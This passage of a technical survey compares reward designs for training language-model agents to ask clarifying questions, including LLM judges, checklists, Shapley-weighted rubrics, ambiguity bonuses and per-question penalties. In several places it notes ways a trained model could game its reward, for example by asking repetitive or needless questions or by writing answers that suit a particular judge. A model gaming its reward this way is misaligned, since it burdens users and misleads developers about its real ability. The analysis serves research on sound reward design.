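| ProUR | Likelihood of the goal or the next tool call | Model in training | The goal and a reference solution |

Researchers can easily supply a known goal or answer when they create the ambiguity themselves, as in PACIFIC. Logs of real conversations contain the user's replies but seldom a full statement of what the user wanted. Some users also don't know what they want at the start. For example, a person who asks for help with a speech may discover what they want to say only by answering questions, so there is no goal text to score.

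When a target does exist, its wording affects the reward. Goals in τ-Bench originally included personality descriptions such as "shy" or "organized", which no useful question would reveal. Deng and colleagues had a language model remove these descriptions and rewrite the rest as plain sentences before training.

InfoPO and the entropy reward do not need a target text, but they depend more on the model already being competent. If a model ignores what users tell it, their replies barely change its next message, and even an excellent question earns almost no reward from InfoPO. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that no reward of this kind can help if every practice conversation is meaningless. The entropy reward is similarly limited, because a recommender that knows few films will name the same ones whatever the user says. Bai and colleagues' training still used known answers indirectly, because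 their simulated user followed a reference conversation between two people and could end the dialogue once the recommender named the film in it.

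## Rewarding questions by judges, rubrics and checklists

A trainer can also have a second language model, called an LLM judge, grade each question. The judge can consider things that a likelihood score misses, such as whether a user could answer the question. Its grades depend on what it is told to look for. The loosest instructions are to decide only whether the question is a good one. Stricter instructions include a list of what the request left out, or several tests to apply in order.

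### One verdict on each question

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SpeakRL*, trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to ask questions while booking restaurants, hotels and trains. The model writes its private reasoning between one pair of tags and its question to the user between another. Its reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{clarify}}$$

The format part is 1 if both pairs of tags appear in the right order, with partial credit possible if only one pair does. For the other part, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the conversation and the question, and gives 1 if the question is relevant, clear, specific, connected to what came before and constructive, and 0 otherwise.

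The model is prompted to decide whether a question is necessary, but the reward favours asking every time. The judge is instructed to give a 0 whenever the model asks no question, and full format credit also requires a question. A model that correctly decides not to ask therefore earns partial credit at best. This problem is hard to see with the training data used, because Acikgoz and colleagues had Claude write about 25,000 dialogues with deliberate ambiguities and kept only those that succeeded through clarification.

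They tested the model with simulated users who had booking goals:

| Method | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 25.63% | 8.12 |
| Imitating the dialogues | 28.78% | 7.32 |
| DPO | 45.73% | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.17% | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 44.08% | 6.28 |

SpeakRL's lead over DPO is less than half a percentage point, while DPO's results varied by about 3 points between runs. DPO used no judge and learned from pairs of dialogues with the same goal, one where the agent asked and succeeded and one where it didn't ask and failed. Most of the improvement could therefore come from learning that asking works better than guessing on these tasks. The experiment gives little evidence that grading the questions adds anything.

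Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not penalize needless questions, and that a model could exploit this by asking long or repetitive ones. The questions got longer during training, which they interpret as a sign of richer content. Conversations became shorter overall, so needless questions cannot have been a large problem on this test. However, they do not report how often the model asks questions when a request is already clear.

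### Paying for items on a list

A list of criteria narrows what the judge has to assess. Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley argue in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that scoring several criteria separately also gives a model partial credit, instead of the all-or-nothing result of a single verdict.

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) produces such lists automatically. A language model takes a question with a known answer, removes or blurs some details, and records what it changed. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes and hypertension has acute chest pain, and the question is what his heart tracing indicates. The shortened version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain, so the list contains the patient's age, medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the tracing. The judge receives this list, but the policy does not.

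The judge marks which items each question asks about, and the reward follows from that:

| Turn | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives a final answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of the items | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of the items | 1.0 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
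| Last | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Suppose a request lacks two details. Asking about both in one message earns a reward of 1.0, while asking about them one at a time earns 0.8 twice. Splitting the questions therefore earns more than combining them if training adds the rewards across turns (1.6), but less if it averages them (0.8). The paper's implementation notes do not specify which method training uses.

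The penalty for answering early creates a further difficulty. Here is what the published rules would give if the agent had three turns and its final answer were always right:

| Behaviour | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about both details, then answers | 1.0 | −2.0 | – | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Asks about both, asks something irrelevant, answers | 1.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
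| Asks about one, then the other, then answers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.87 |
| Asks about both, asks about both again, answers | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The conversation most convenient for the user gets the lowest reward, and pure repetition gets the highest, because the formula counts the items in the latest question without checking whether the user has already supplied them. The training code may treat an early answer as the last turn, in which case the conversation in the first row would earn a sum of 2.0 and an average of 1.0. It would then tie for first on the average, but repetition would still have the highest sum.

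### More coverage without more accuracy

Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on requests with missing details and another on requests with confident false claims, where the checklist held the claims the agent had to correct. They tested both on 400 conversations of each kind, with at most three turns per conversation. Coverage is the share of answered conversations in which the agent resolved the whole checklist before answering. The redundant-question rate is the share in which it asked at least one unnecessary question after resolving everything.

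| Model | Missing details: accuracy | Coverage | Redundant | False claims: accuracy | Coverage | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 44.3% | 18.8% | 0.8% |
| Trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 62.8% | 64.1% | 21.0% |
| Trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% | 54.8% | 89.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 73.0% | 60.2% | 1.5% |
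| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 74.9% | 2.5% |

Training on requests with missing details nearly doubled the model's accuracy on them, and it rarely asked redundant questions in response. A version trained only to imitate example dialogues was less accurate, at 42.5 percent, and had a higher redundant-question rate, at 11.1 percent.

The paper concludes that accuracy consistently rises with coverage, but this does not hold between the two trained models. In conversations with missing details, the model trained on false claims covered the list 13 points more often than the other but was no more accurate. In conversations with false claims, its coverage was 25 points higher and its accuracy 8 points lower. Gemini gave the right answer in over half of the conversations with missing details but covered the whole list in an eighth of them.

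A likely reason is that the checklist includes every detail that was removed, even those that don't affect the answer. If any middle-aged or elderly patient with that heart tracing would get the same diagnosis, asking for the exact age earns a reward for gaining information that doesn't help with the diagnosis.

Training also made the models ask unnecessary questions. On IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks, the two models' ask rates rose from 64.7 percent to 94.1 and 100 percent on vague tasks, and from 0 to 37.5 and 50 percent on clear ones. These percentages fit a test with 17 vague tasks and only 8 clear ones, so the increase on clear tasks amounts to three or four tasks.

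### Estimating which details matter

The natural remedy is to give higher rewards for questions about details that affect the result. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) does this for software issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. Its model, CLARITI, reads an incomplete issue and writes one set of questions. GPT-5 plays the user and answers from the full issue. A separate coding agent then attempts the work and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests.

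They sort missing information into six categories, such as error messages and software versions, and estimate each one's contribution with Shapley values. These come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A member's share is the average amount the member adds, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. For category *i* among the set *N* of *n* categories, it is

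$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *v*(*S*) is the success rate when the issue contains only the categories in *S*.

In an invented example with two categories of information, the error message and the version, an agent solves 20 percent of issues with neither, 36 percent with the error message alone, 24 percent with the version alone and 44 percent with both. The error message adds 16 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 18. The version adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 6. The two values add up to the full 24-point improvement.

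Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite issues with some categories of information removed, then ran the coding agent on 700 of the rewritten issues. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8 percent on the full issues to 23.7 percent on the rewritten ones. They then fitted three statistical models that predict success from the categories present, and averaged the absolute size of each category's effect on the predictions.

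The paper gives two sets of weights based on these effects. The table shows the set from the main text rescaled so that error information has a weight of 1 in both sets. It also shows the share of each model's questions in each category.

| Category | Weight, main text | Weight, appendix | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
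| Implementation details | 0.54 | 0.60 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.48 | 0.59 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.42 | 0.42 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.31 | 0.58 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.19 | 0.23 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The sets of weights differ most on expected behaviour. The evaluation probably used the appendix weights, because applying them to CLARITI's mix of questions gives an average of 0.62, which matches its reported relevance score.

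The weights are rough. The confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the ranking as only an indicative trend. The statistical models were right more than 80 percent of the time, against the paper's baseline of 52 percent. But the agent failed on about 76 percent of the rewritten issues, so always predicting failure would be right almost as often. Averaging absolute effects also ignores their direction, so a category that made the agent do worse could still get a high weight.

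Another inconsistency affects the argument for having weights. The paper says the most frequently missing information is not the most useful. Its text reports that expected behaviour is missing from 65 percent of badly underspecified issues and error information from 33 percent, but its table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful and the most often missing, and much of the mismatch between usefulness and frequency disappears.

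### Four tests in order

Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded CLARITI using a judge, Qwen3-32B, which scored each set of questions between 0 and 1 on each of four tests. Rewarding CLARITI for the coding agent's success would have required a full run of the agent, with up to 30 steps, for every set of questions it tried.

| Test | What it measures | A failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Not redundant | Share of questions the incomplete issue doesn't already answer | Asking for the exit code when the issue states it |
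| Not generic | Share of questions unlike the others in the set and those recently written for other issues | Asking everyone for their software versions, whatever the problem |
| Answerable | Share of questions that the full issue answers | Asking in what order hidden internal components run |
| Relevant | Average weight of the questions' categories | Asking mostly about external references |

The reward is the plain average of the four scores, but a set that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two tests gets nothing for the later ones.

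The order matters because of this cut-off. Suppose one set has four questions, three of which ask for facts already in the issue. It scores 0.25 for redundancy, but every question counts as answerable because the full issue contains those facts too. With 1 for variety and 0.6 for relevance, its average would be 0.71. A second set asks four new questions, of which the user can answer one. It scores 1 for redundancy, 1 for variety, 0.25 for answerability and 0.6 for relevance, which also averages 0.71. Without the cut-off, a set that mostly repeats the issue would score the same as one that looks for missing information. With it, the first set drops to 0.06.

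The test for generic questions similarly protects the later scores. Without it, a model could earn a high reward by asking everyone for "the full error message", a request that suits almost any bug report and belongs to the most valuable category.

During training, the model first learned to avoid redundant questions and then to ask more varied ones, while answerability and relevance improved more slowly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that the order of the tests acts as a curriculum. That is plausible, but they did not try a different order or remove either of the first two tests.

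### What CLARITI achieved

The results come from 250 issues. GPT-5 judged answerability and relevance here, to avoid relying on the judge used in training.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Answerable | Relevance | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 0.339 | 0.576 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 0.369 | 0.580 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 0.382 | 0.583 | 1.5 |
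| CLARITI without the answerability test | 24.4% | 0.341 | 0.613 | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance test | 32.0% | 0.390 | 0.596 | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 0.373 | 0.622 | 3.0 |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | – | – | 0 |

CLARITI, with only 8 billion parameters, effectively tied with GPT-5, solving three more issues while asking 41 percent fewer questions. It recovered three quarters of the success lost to missing information.

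CLARITI and GPT-5 differ in style on an issue in which a user of Sphinx, a documentation tool, reports unwanted spaces in a PDF. CLARITI asks for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, an example that reproduces the problem, and the software versions. GPT-5 asks, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file are explicit or come from "TeX glue", the typesetting system's stretchable spacing, which few people reporting a bug would know. This fits an earlier comparison in the same paper, which found that users could more often answer requests for things they could see, copy or run.

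Removing the answerability test cut success by 12.4 points, almost to the level without any questions, although the share of answerable questions fell only from 0.373 to 0.341. Vijayvargiya and colleagues explain that unanswerable questions fill the coding agent's context with useless text. But the full version asked more questions that failed the answerability check, about 1.9 per issue compared with 1.6 without the test. The version without the relevance test drew about as many useful replies as the one without the answerability test (0.86 and 0.85 per issue), yet its success rate was 7.6 points higher. The difference must come from what the questions were about or from chance differences between training runs, so the ablation supports keeping the answerability test but doesn't show why it helps.

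CLARITI asks few questions even though its reward doesn't count them, probably because every score is a proportion or an average, so dropping a weak question raises it. On one issue, where GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable, CLARITI asked nothing. But the reward has no term for completeness, so one perfect question about an error message would score the maximum even if the issue lacked three other important details. AskBench, the benchmark and reward built by Zhao and colleagues, has the opposite bias, since it rewards covering its checklist and barely discourages extra questions about the items on it. *HiL-Bench*, a set of software and database tasks with built-in obstacles, trains agents on a score called Ask-F1, which counts both the obstacles an agent uncovers and the precision of its questions.

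### Questions about images

A reward can also combine a judge with simple rules. Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, work with questions that depend on something outside a picture. For example, whether a snowy photo dates from the first or second half of the year may depend on the country. A separate classifier decides whether to ask, and the reward, called GRPO-CR, trains only the wording of the question. It has five parts:

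| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ends in a question mark and has under 50 words | +0.5, otherwise −0.5 |
| Has a specific form and a keyword for the type of ambiguity, such as "country" | +0.3 for both, +0.1 for one, −0.1 for neither |
| The reply changes the final answer | +0.5, otherwise −0.3 |
| Shares few words with the original question | +0.3, down to −0.3 for a near copy |
| Resembles a question that people had checked, as judged by GPT-4o | 0 to 1 |

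The third part rewards a changed answer, whether or not the new answer is correct. If a misleading reply turns a right answer into a wrong one, the question still earns 0.5. The fifth part reduces this problem because the checked question targets the detail that matters.

When Cao and colleagues removed parts of the reward, a measure of how often questions resolved the ambiguity fell from 0.248 to between 0.107 and 0.145. Removing the penalty for near copies, which only compares words, caused the largest drop. With the full reward, the 7-billion-parameter version of the system answered 34.5 percent of questions correctly on ClearVQA, a dataset it had not trained on. A version trained by imitation answered 16.5 percent correctly, and the original model 8.3 percent.

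### A robot that asks which cup

A household robot's task is longer because it must find out what is in the room before it can ask a sensible question. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulate a robot that is told "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in a home with several cups. The robot can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size.

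Before training, the language model Llama 3 receives the full contents of the home and the identity of the right cup. It writes out the intermediate goals and all the best sequences of questions. At each step, the robot then earns

$$r_t = r_1 \mathbb{1}_{\text{success}} + r_2 \mathbb{1}_{\text{subgoal}} + r_3 \mathbb{1}_{\text{useful question}} - r_4 \mathbb{1}_{\text{over budget}} - r_5$$

Each symbol 𝟙 is 1 if its event happens and 0 otherwise, and *r*₅ is a small penalty for every step. The rewards for useful questions add up to 1 over the task. Whether a question is useful depends on the room. If all four cups are on the table, "Is it the red cup?" earns a reward, but "Is it on the table?" earns nothing.

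| Reward | Success in new homes | Success on harder tasks | Questions asked, relative to the minimum in new homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Success and intermediate goals | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 times |
| The full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 times |

With a reward for success alone, the robot learned nothing, presumably because it had almost no successes to learn from. The reward for useful questions appears to make a large difference, but some of the improvement may come from better searching. In the second row, Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only steps that involved the right cup, while the full reward also encouraged the robot to find all the cups first.

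Even with the full reward, the robot asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed, despite a penalty for exceeding the minimum. When it could ask more questions without a penalty, it asked more and succeeded more often.

### Errors in the criteria and in the judge

All these rewards are attractive because they take little compute and are easy to inspect. A judge reads a few short texts, whereas an outcome reward might need a whole coding session, and Ramrakhya and colleagues could compute every reward before training began. When a model does badly, its developers can look up which item it missed or which test it failed, then change the criteria.

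The drawback is that training teaches the agent to meet the criteria even when they are flawed. AskBench's list rewards questions about details that do not affect the answer, and under SpeakRL's instructions an agent cannot score well by staying silent. Both problems come from rules that people wrote, so even a perfectly accurate judge would not remove them.

Judges also make mistakes. In 84 percent of cases, Cao and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o's verdict on whether a question resolved the ambiguity. Their training method samples only two questions for each picture and reinforces the one with the higher reward, so a single wrong verdict can make it favor the worse question.

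A model may also learn to write answers that suit a particular judge. Zhao and colleagues used the same judge for training and testing, and better clarification doesn't easily explain some of their results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that omit no needed information, the model trained on false claims rose from 30.9 to 78.1 percent and overtook GPT-4.1. Practice at correcting users is unlikely to have taught a 7-billion-parameter model that much science. On mathematics problems, whose answers are easier to check, the same model fell from 76 to 72 percent. One possible explanation is that it learned to write answers the judge accepts, which would also inflate its accuracy in conversations.

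CLARITI's main result is less vulnerable to this problem because software tests, not a judge, determine whether the coding agent succeeded. However, its criteria come from one kind of work, and judged rewards may not transfer well to others, as Deng, Li and colleagues found on their airline tasks.

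## Teaching the agent when to ask and when to stop

A reward for useful questions helps an agent choose "Which year?" over "Could you provide more context?", but it may do little to make the agent ask at all. CIGAsk, a method that Li and colleagues trained on financial questions, subtracts the group's average from each question's information reward, so each question is scored only against other questions in the group. If just one of the five rollouts in a group contains a question, that question's information advantage is zero, however helpful the reply was. Only the reward for the final answer's quality can then favour asking over guessing, and in CIGAsk that signal proved weak.

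To strengthen an agent's training on when to ask and when to stop, researchers have added a bonus based on ambiguity labels, a penalty for each question, and a separate model that chooses between asking and answering.

### A bonus based on ambiguity labels

Every request in PACIFIC, the financial dataset, has a label that marks it as ambiguous or clear. Li and colleagues use the label to add a bonus or a penalty at the end of each rollout:

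| Request | Agent asks at least once | Agent never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

They call the bonus asymmetric because an agent that correctly stays silent on a clear request earns 0 instead of +0.3. This may look like a small detail, but it changes how sure the agent has to be before it asks. Suppose the agent thinks a request is ambiguous with probability *p*. The expected bonus is

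$$\text{ask: } 0.3p - 0.3(1-p) = 0.3(2p-1), \qquad \text{stay silent: } -0.3p$$

If *p* is the probability that a request needs a clarifying question, asking is better when 2*p* − 1 is greater than −*p*, or when *p* is above one third. If silence on clear requests also earned +0.3, the expected reward for staying silent would be 0.3(1 − 2*p*), and the break-even point would be one half. Giving no reward for that silence therefore makes the agent readier to ask. Missing a needed question earns 0.6 less than asking it, while asking an unneeded question earns only 0.3 less than staying silent.

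The rest of the reward can lower the threshold further. If asking also raises the answer's score by 0.3 on ambiguous requests, the agent gains 0.9 by asking when the request is ambiguous and loses 0.3 when it is clear. Asking then increases the expected reward when *p*, the probability that the request is ambiguous, exceeds one quarter.

The share of ambiguous requests in the training data also matters. An agent that cannot tell ambiguous requests from clear ones would maximize its bonus by never asking on PACIFIC, where 16 percent of requests are ambiguous, and always asking on AmbigNQ, another of Li and colleagues' training sets, where 79 percent are.

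A label also doesn't record whether the ambiguity matters. An annotator could reasonably label a request for the price of "that jacket" ambiguous even if both jackets cost $80, and the bonus would then reward a useless question.

### What the bonus changed

Li and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model without the bonus, without the information reward, and without either:

| Version | Answer score (F1) | F1 after asking | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
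|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No information reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model asked no questions on the test, even though it had been trained to imitate example conversations that included them. Most of the later increase came from the bonus, which raised the ask rate from 17.1 to 87.3 percent on ambiguous requests and from 3.6 to 26.0 percent on clear ones when added to the information reward.

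The second increase leads to many unnecessary questions because most requests are clear. Out of 1,000 requests with PACIFIC's mix, 160 are ambiguous and 840 are clear. The full model asks about roughly 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones, so 61 percent of its questions are unnecessary. Without the bonus, it asks about roughly 27 ambiguous requests and 30 clear ones, so 53 percent of its questions are unnecessary. The bonus made the model ask about far more of the ambiguous requests, but it did not make a given question more likely to be necessary.

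The bonus itself allows this, because an agent that asks whenever the chance of ambiguity exceeds one third can put up to two thirds of its questions to users whose requests were clear. An agent that can tell clear requests from ambiguous ones need not ask so many unnecessary questions. When Li and colleagues repeated the training on another open model, Gemma 2 9B, the trained model asked on 81.3 percent of ambiguous requests and 3.1 percent of clear ones. At PACIFIC's mix of ambiguous and clear requests, about 17 percent of its questions would be unnecessary. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so part of the difference between the models could be luck.

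The effect on answer quality is less certain. Li and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.1 and 0.5. Changing the size affects only how much the bonus counts relative to the answer, and the break-even point stays at one third. With these bonuses, the agent asked questions on 68.1 and 78.9 percent of ambiguous requests, compared with 17.1 percent without a bonus. But the answer scores were 0.702 and 0.703, lower than the 0.736 reached without one. There is no obvious reason why a bonus would help at 0.3 and hurt at both 0.1 and 0.5, so the answer score may vary by several points between runs.

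The bonus rewards any question, good or bad. As a result, when Li and colleagues trained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model with the bonus but no information reward, it asked about as often as the full version, but its answers after asking scored close to zero. In the larger model, the bonus also improved the questions. Without it, about twice as many questions failed, usually because the model wrote the user's reply itself or restated the request without asking anything.

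The larger model asked a clarifying question only 5.6 and 9.4 percent of the time on two sets of general-knowledge questions it had not trained on. When asked "who won oscar for best director this month", it sensibly asked which year the user meant. So the bonus did not make the model question every request, but the method still depends on someone labelling thousands of training requests. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's sampled answers disagree, but they have not tried it.

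### Charging for each question

Penalizing the agent for each question requires no labels, because a question that doesn't improve the answer lowers the reward. The idea comes from spoken dialogue systems. Jason Williams and Steve Young (2007) treated such a system as a decision-maker that cannot observe what the user wants and assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. Designers of these systems typically gave a large reward for a successful dialogue and subtracted a small amount for every turn.

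The ratio of the penalty per turn to the reward for success determines how much a question must raise the chance of success to be worth asking. If the reward is 20 and the penalty is 1, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Khebour and Krishnaswamy set the same threshold in their shopping dialogues, where a right answer earns 2 more than a wrong one and each question carries a penalty of 0.1.

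Nobody knows the correct penalty for asking a question, and it probably differs between people and situations. A driver using a voice assistant can answer a short question more easily than listen to a long list of possible answers, while someone at a desk may prefer to skim the list. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains one model to adapt to whatever penalty it is given.

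Their assistant can give one answer, give several answers that cover different meanings, or ask a question. Its prompt states two prices, α for each question and β for each word of the final answer. The reward is

$$R = \text{F1} - \alpha \cdot (\text{number of questions}) - \beta \cdot (\text{words in the answer})$$

where F1 is the score of the user's final answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

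One of their test questions is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both meanings are equally likely and that the assistant knows either total only 30 percent of the time. A one-word guess scores 15 on average. An eight-word answer covering both teams scores 30, because the user can pick out the relevant part. Asking first and then giving a one-word answer also scores 30. After the charges, the rewards are:

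| Price of a question | Price of a word | One answer | Both answers | Question, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | −10 | **23** |
| 20 | 0.1 | 14.9 | **29.2** | 9.9 |
| 20 | 5 | **10** | −10 | 5 |

The request and the assistant's knowledge are the same in every row, but the best choice is different each time.

### Learning to follow the price

Berant and colleagues use Gemma 2 9B for both the assistant and the simulated user. They train only the assistant, over three rounds.

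1. The two models hold 192 conversations about each request, with randomly chosen prices. A question costs 0, 2 or 20, a word costs 0.1, 0.7 or 5, and the assistant may ask at most one question.
2. For each pair of prices, the researchers compare four courses of action: one answer or several, with or without a question first. They average each course's reward over all the meanings the user might have.
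3. They keep the course with the highest average and, for each meaning, the best conversation that followed it.
4. They fine-tune the assistant to imitate those conversations.

Averaging over meanings stops a lucky guess from winning, because the same guess fails with users who meant something else.

They tested the method on 640 PACIFIC requests, half of them ambiguous. The table gives averages over all nine pairs of prices:

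| Method | Reward, ambiguous | Reward, clear | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives one answer | 42.4 | 56.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks, then gives one answer | 45.5 | 46.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to reason about the prices | 33.0 | 52.1 | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Trained | 54.3 | 65.7 | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Best course of action in hindsight | 65.2 | 71.0 | 43.5% | 15.6% |

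Without training, the model did worse when it chose for itself than when it always gave one answer. Training improved the reward on both kinds of request, through better answers as well as better decisions. On clear requests, the trained model's answers scored 79.5, compared with 71.5 for the original model. The 20.6 percent ask rate on clear requests is less concerning because a third of the conversations had no penalty for asking.

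The clearest evidence that the model follows the price comes from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with several annotated meanings. Berant and colleagues compared their model with two stronger ones that read the same prices in their prompts:

| Model | Question costs 0 | Costs 2 | Costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
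| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for questions rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as it should, so later models may need less training for this. However, it gave several answers in at least 58 percent of conversations, whatever the penalty on words, and its average reward on ambiguous questions was −19.9, compared with 6.6 for the small trained model. The trained model also responded sensibly to penalties that were not in its training, with ask rates between those for the neighbouring penalties.

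The trained model's individual choices are less reliable than these averages. Raising the penalty for asking a question from 0 to 20 changes the best decision for only some requests. On PACIFIC, the model changed its decision in 62 percent of the cases where it should have, and 58 percent of the changes it made were right. On AmbigQA, the figures were 45 and 49 percent.

Someone still has to decide how much to penalize the assistant for asking a question. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring this penalty from users' behaviour but leave that for later work. Because their assistant can ask only one question, the experiment doesn't show when an assistant should stop asking.

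### A game that counts the questions needed

Khebour and Krishnaswamy built a test of when an agent stops asking questions from SIMMC 2.1, a collection of dialogues between shoppers and an assistant, set in pictured shops. The agent reads the conversation and a list of the objects the user could mean, with each one's brand, price, review score, sizes and position. Colours and patterns stay hidden. The agent may ask up to three questions before it has to name an object, each about one of eleven properties, such as the brand or which half of the scene the object is in. A scripted user always replies truthfully.

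An oracle, a program with access to the correct answer, determines how many questions each episode needs. It keeps asking about the property that best splits the remaining objects until only one is left. In one episode, a user asks about the sizes of a grey jacket, and eight objects could be the one the user means. Asking about the brand leaves five, asking whether it is on the left or right leaves two, and asking whether it is at the top or bottom leaves one, so the episode needs three questions.

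Deciding whether to ask is very easy in this game because the list contains a single object when the request is clear. The agent only has to notice whether there is more than one. After imitating the oracle on just 150 episodes, a model made this decision almost perfectly, but it named the right object in only 33 percent of a sample of episodes that needed two or more questions. An agent in a real shop would have to work out the candidates for itself. The game is therefore more useful for testing which questions an agent chooses and when it stops than for testing whether it can tell that it should ask.

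Only about a tenth of the real training episodes need more than one question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy therefore made 18,600 synthetic ones by changing which objects were candidates and which was correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the oracle on the real and synthetic episodes together, then used the result as the starting point for three kinds of reinforcement learning, on the real episodes alone. The last three columns below give the share of episodes in which the agent named the right object after exactly as many questions as the oracle:

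| Method | Average reward | Needs one question | Needs two | Needs three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.938 | 97.6% | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 99.0% | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98.3% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 97.8% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The average rewards are close because few test episodes need more than one question. On those that do, the models trained with GRPO and ArCHer did much worse than the model they started from. In the grey jacket episode, both asked about the brand and the side of the scene, then guessed wrongly between the last two jackets.

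### Why GRPO stopped too soon

One of the five GRPO runs lowered the average. It stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 training episodes and finished with a reward of 0.881, while the other four averaged about 0.937, about the same as imitation. GRPO was also generally weaker on the hardest episodes, where it stopped after the right number of questions 35.0 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for imitation. On a separate development set, one run asked no questions, which is hard to reconcile with the main test, where every run asked on every ambiguous episode.

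The reward itself clearly favours the extra question. If two objects remain after one question, guessing earns 0.9 half the time and −1.1 the other half, for an average of −0.1. Asking again and then answering correctly earns 0.8. The trouble may come from the way GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, three ask the second question and one guesses:

| The guess is | Reward for the guess | Reward for the other three | Advantage of the guess | Advantage of the other three |
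|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | −1.1 | 0.8 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

The two cases are equally likely, so the guess has an average advantage of zero and GRPO does not favor asking. This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes gaining 0.1 by skipping the question count as much as losing 1.9 through a wrong answer. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the guess would have an average advantage of about −0.68.

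Khebour and Krishnaswamy do not test this explanation, but it fits a model that starts out asking correctly and then, in one run, drifts away from doing so. The problem is worst when guesses are rare, as they are after good imitation training. When the group has two guesses and two questions, asking again has a positive average advantage, about +0.27.

GRPO also updated the model only 38 to 66 times during a pass over 11,035 episodes, presumably because the starting model already did so well that most groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

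ArCHer avoids GRPO's problem of giving every turn the same credit by training a critic to estimate the value of each message. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's version, the critic also decides whether to ask or answer, while another part of the system learns to write the messages. This version too tended to answer one question early. Its results were still improving when training ended, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

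Imitation had an advantage because the oracle supplied the best action at every step. That would be hard to reproduce elsewhere, since the oracle must know the right object and exactly which others remain. Reinforcement learning needs only the result of each episode. An imitating model also can't adjust to a change in the penalty for asking a question, because its training counts an unnecessary question and a wrong answer simply as departures from the oracle.

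### A separate chooser

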